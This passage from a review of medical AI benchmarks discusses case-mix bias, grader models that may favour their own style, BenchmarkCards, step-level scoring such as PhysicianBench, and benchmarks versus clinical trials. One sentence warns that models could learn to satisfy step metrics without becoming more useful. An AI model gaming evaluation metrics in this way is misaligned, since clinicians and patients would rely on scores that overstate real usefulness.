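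Vatanparvar and colleagues deliberately used 1,200 cases that differ from an ordinary clinic's. Two-thirds involve several diseases or several drugs, and transgender and non-binary patients together make up almost half. This mix provides enough cases to compare groups of patients, but it makes the overall average a poor estimate for any real clinic. The team acknowledges that the shares don't reflect "a natural case mix".

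The strongest models scored higher on complicated cases than on simple ones, perhaps because a long list of diseases and drugs led them to answer more carefully, while weaker models scored lower. Oversampling complicated cases therefore makes the difference between strong and weak models look larger than it would be in a clinic where most requests are simple.

Changing the weights can correct how often each attribute appears, but not how often attributes occur together. The software draws most attributes independently, so age-related illnesses are no more common among the benchmark's older patients than among its younger ones. About 2% of the cases are impossible or highly implausible, such as a pregnant patient recorded as male. The team kept these cases to test whether models would detect the contradiction. Clinicians rated the patient records 4.91 out of 5 for realism, but realistic records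 can still contain the wrong mix of patients.

When a case gives a model little opportunity to show a quality such as safe behaviour, the model scores 4 out of 5 by default, which counts as a pass. The four best models passed 98–99% of cases on clinical safety, but some of those cases contained little danger for a model to miss. Their few outright failures were mostly in mental health emergencies, where they omitted a crisis line number. A clinic should ask for the failure rate among those emergencies alone.

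The two models that graded the conversations, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also came first and second among the ten models tested. They weren't shown which model wrote each reply, but they may have favored replies in a style like their own. Their safety scores were almost a full point lower than clinicians' on the five-point scale, so they may understate how clinicians would rate the models. All ten models did worst on triage, with pass rates from 32% to 88%, often because a model carried out a routine request without first asking about the patient's symptoms.

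### BenchmarkCards and staged evaluation

The designs above all differ from the clinic's work in some way, and a buyer can easily overlook the differences. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez et al., May 2026) proposes that every benchmark come with a BenchmarkCard, a form where the developers record who wrote the items, whether each item contains all the necessary information, whether the model gets one message or a conversation, who makes the final decision, and what outcome the score measures. A clinic then notes beside each entry whether the same is true of its own use.

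Raman and colleagues divide the assumptions into two kinds. Task assumptions are about the conversation, for example that patients describe their symptoms as completely as a doctor would. Researchers can test these by comparing transcripts. Outcome assumptions are about what happens afterwards, for example that people follow correct advice, and testing them requires data on what people do.

Their staged evaluation follows from this division:

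1. Compare the BenchmarkCard with the intended use.
2. Collect conversations from that use.
3. Measure how much performance drops under the real conditions, and improve the model until the drop is small.
4. Decide which outcome assumptions matter most and lack evidence.
5. Test those in behavioural studies or randomized trials.

As an illustration, Raman and colleagues reanalysed the British trial in which models alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time, but participants using them did so only 34% of the time. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with participants' own words lowered the models' accuracy by 12 points, to 83%, and moving from a single message to a conversation lowered it by another 19, to 64%. They attribute the remaining 30 points to outcome assumptions, mainly that users would adopt the model's answer. The split comes from one trial, and reordering the steps would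 change the points assigned to the first two.

They conclude that the gap between benchmarks and use comes from unstated assumptions, not poor benchmark design. Their own figures only half support this, because a benchmark with patients' own messages and real conversations would have removed about half of the gap, and building one is a design choice. Stating an assumption also doesn't make a score more accurate. But they are right that no set of questions can measure whether people will follow good advice.

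The cards may still be useful because they are cheap and would stop a buyer from overlooking an obvious mismatch. The example card doesn't list the share of each question type, so a clinic would also need a query profile. Raman and colleagues answer the objection about cost by arguing that testing task assumptions takes only a few samples from the intended use. Those samples may show that patients write shorter messages than doctors do, but they would probably include no messages about suicide. Nobody has yet tested whether the cards improve decisions.

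### Scoring the steps as well as the answer

Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues want benchmarks to score the whole course of care for models that order tests or search records. A model that finds appendicitis after three unnecessary scans gives the same final answer as one that examines the patient and orders a single ultrasound, but the extra scans cost money and delay treatment. They propose scoring whether each action was sensible at that point, whether the model avoided unsafe steps, and whether it used tests and money sparingly.

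PhysicianBench, a benchmark in the *Nature Medicine* supplement, is an early example. It has 100 tasks based on real requests from primary care doctors to specialists, with 670 checkpoints for the steps within them. The average task takes 27 actions in a simulated record system. Checkpoints can show where a model went wrong, but they also give developers more to train for. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues warn that models could learn to satisfy the metrics without becoming more useful, and that building such tests will require a lot of money and sustained expert work.

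GMJ News' *Medical AI needs rigorous superintelligence tests, Nature Medicine warns* (2026) reports that a *Nature Medicine* comment calls for standardized tests based on clinical tasks before hospitals adopt medical AI. The comment's supplement lists eight comparisons of physicians and AI, six of which relied on written vignettes or actors playing patients. One randomized trial involved 92 physicians but only five vignettes, so it could estimate differences among doctors far better than differences among cases. A standard test would make results easier to compare, but its case mix would be wrong for many hospitals. A shared pool of items with published labels would let each hospital weight the items to fit its own case mix.

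### Better benchmarks or clinical trials

Some researchers doubt that benchmarks deserve so much attention. In Science News' *Medical AI tools are growing, but are they being tested properly?*, Deborah Raji and colleagues call current benchmarks a distraction that can't measure clinical ability. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, warns that AI research may repeat a mistake from efforts to measure quality of care, in which some process measures became standard despite weak evidence that they helped patients. He cites the Kenyan trial, in which the notes improved without a clear effect on treatment failure. Raman and colleagues describe another study in which health workers thought more highly of notes written with AI assistance, but the assistance did not help them decide which patients needed tests such as those for malaria.

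Only a trial can show whether patients do better with a tool, but trials have selection problems too. A trial tests one version of the tool in the clinics that agreed to take part, and the developer may have replaced the model before the results appear. Trials are also poor at detecting rare dangers. If 0.4% of the 9,691 patients in the Kenyan trial had been suicidal, there would have been about 39 of them, split between two groups. The general practice can test a model on 200 messages from suicidal patients without putting anyone at risk, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

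Validating a benchmark against patients' health would be very slow. To find out whether higher scores lead to better health, researchers need benchmark scores and patient outcomes for many models, and a typical trial tests only one. A medical practice that plans to use a model to draft replies to patients could more quickly check whether the question set predicts accuracy on new messages. The model would draft replies for a month without anyone seeing them, and doctors would then judge the drafts against the replies actually sent. This test would not show whether seeing the drafts changes what doctors write.

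If a doctor always reads the model's drafts, a good question set and a month of hidden drafts may be enough to justify a cautious start. A chatbot that advises millions of people directly should also have a randomized trial, because its effect depends on whether they understand and follow the advice.
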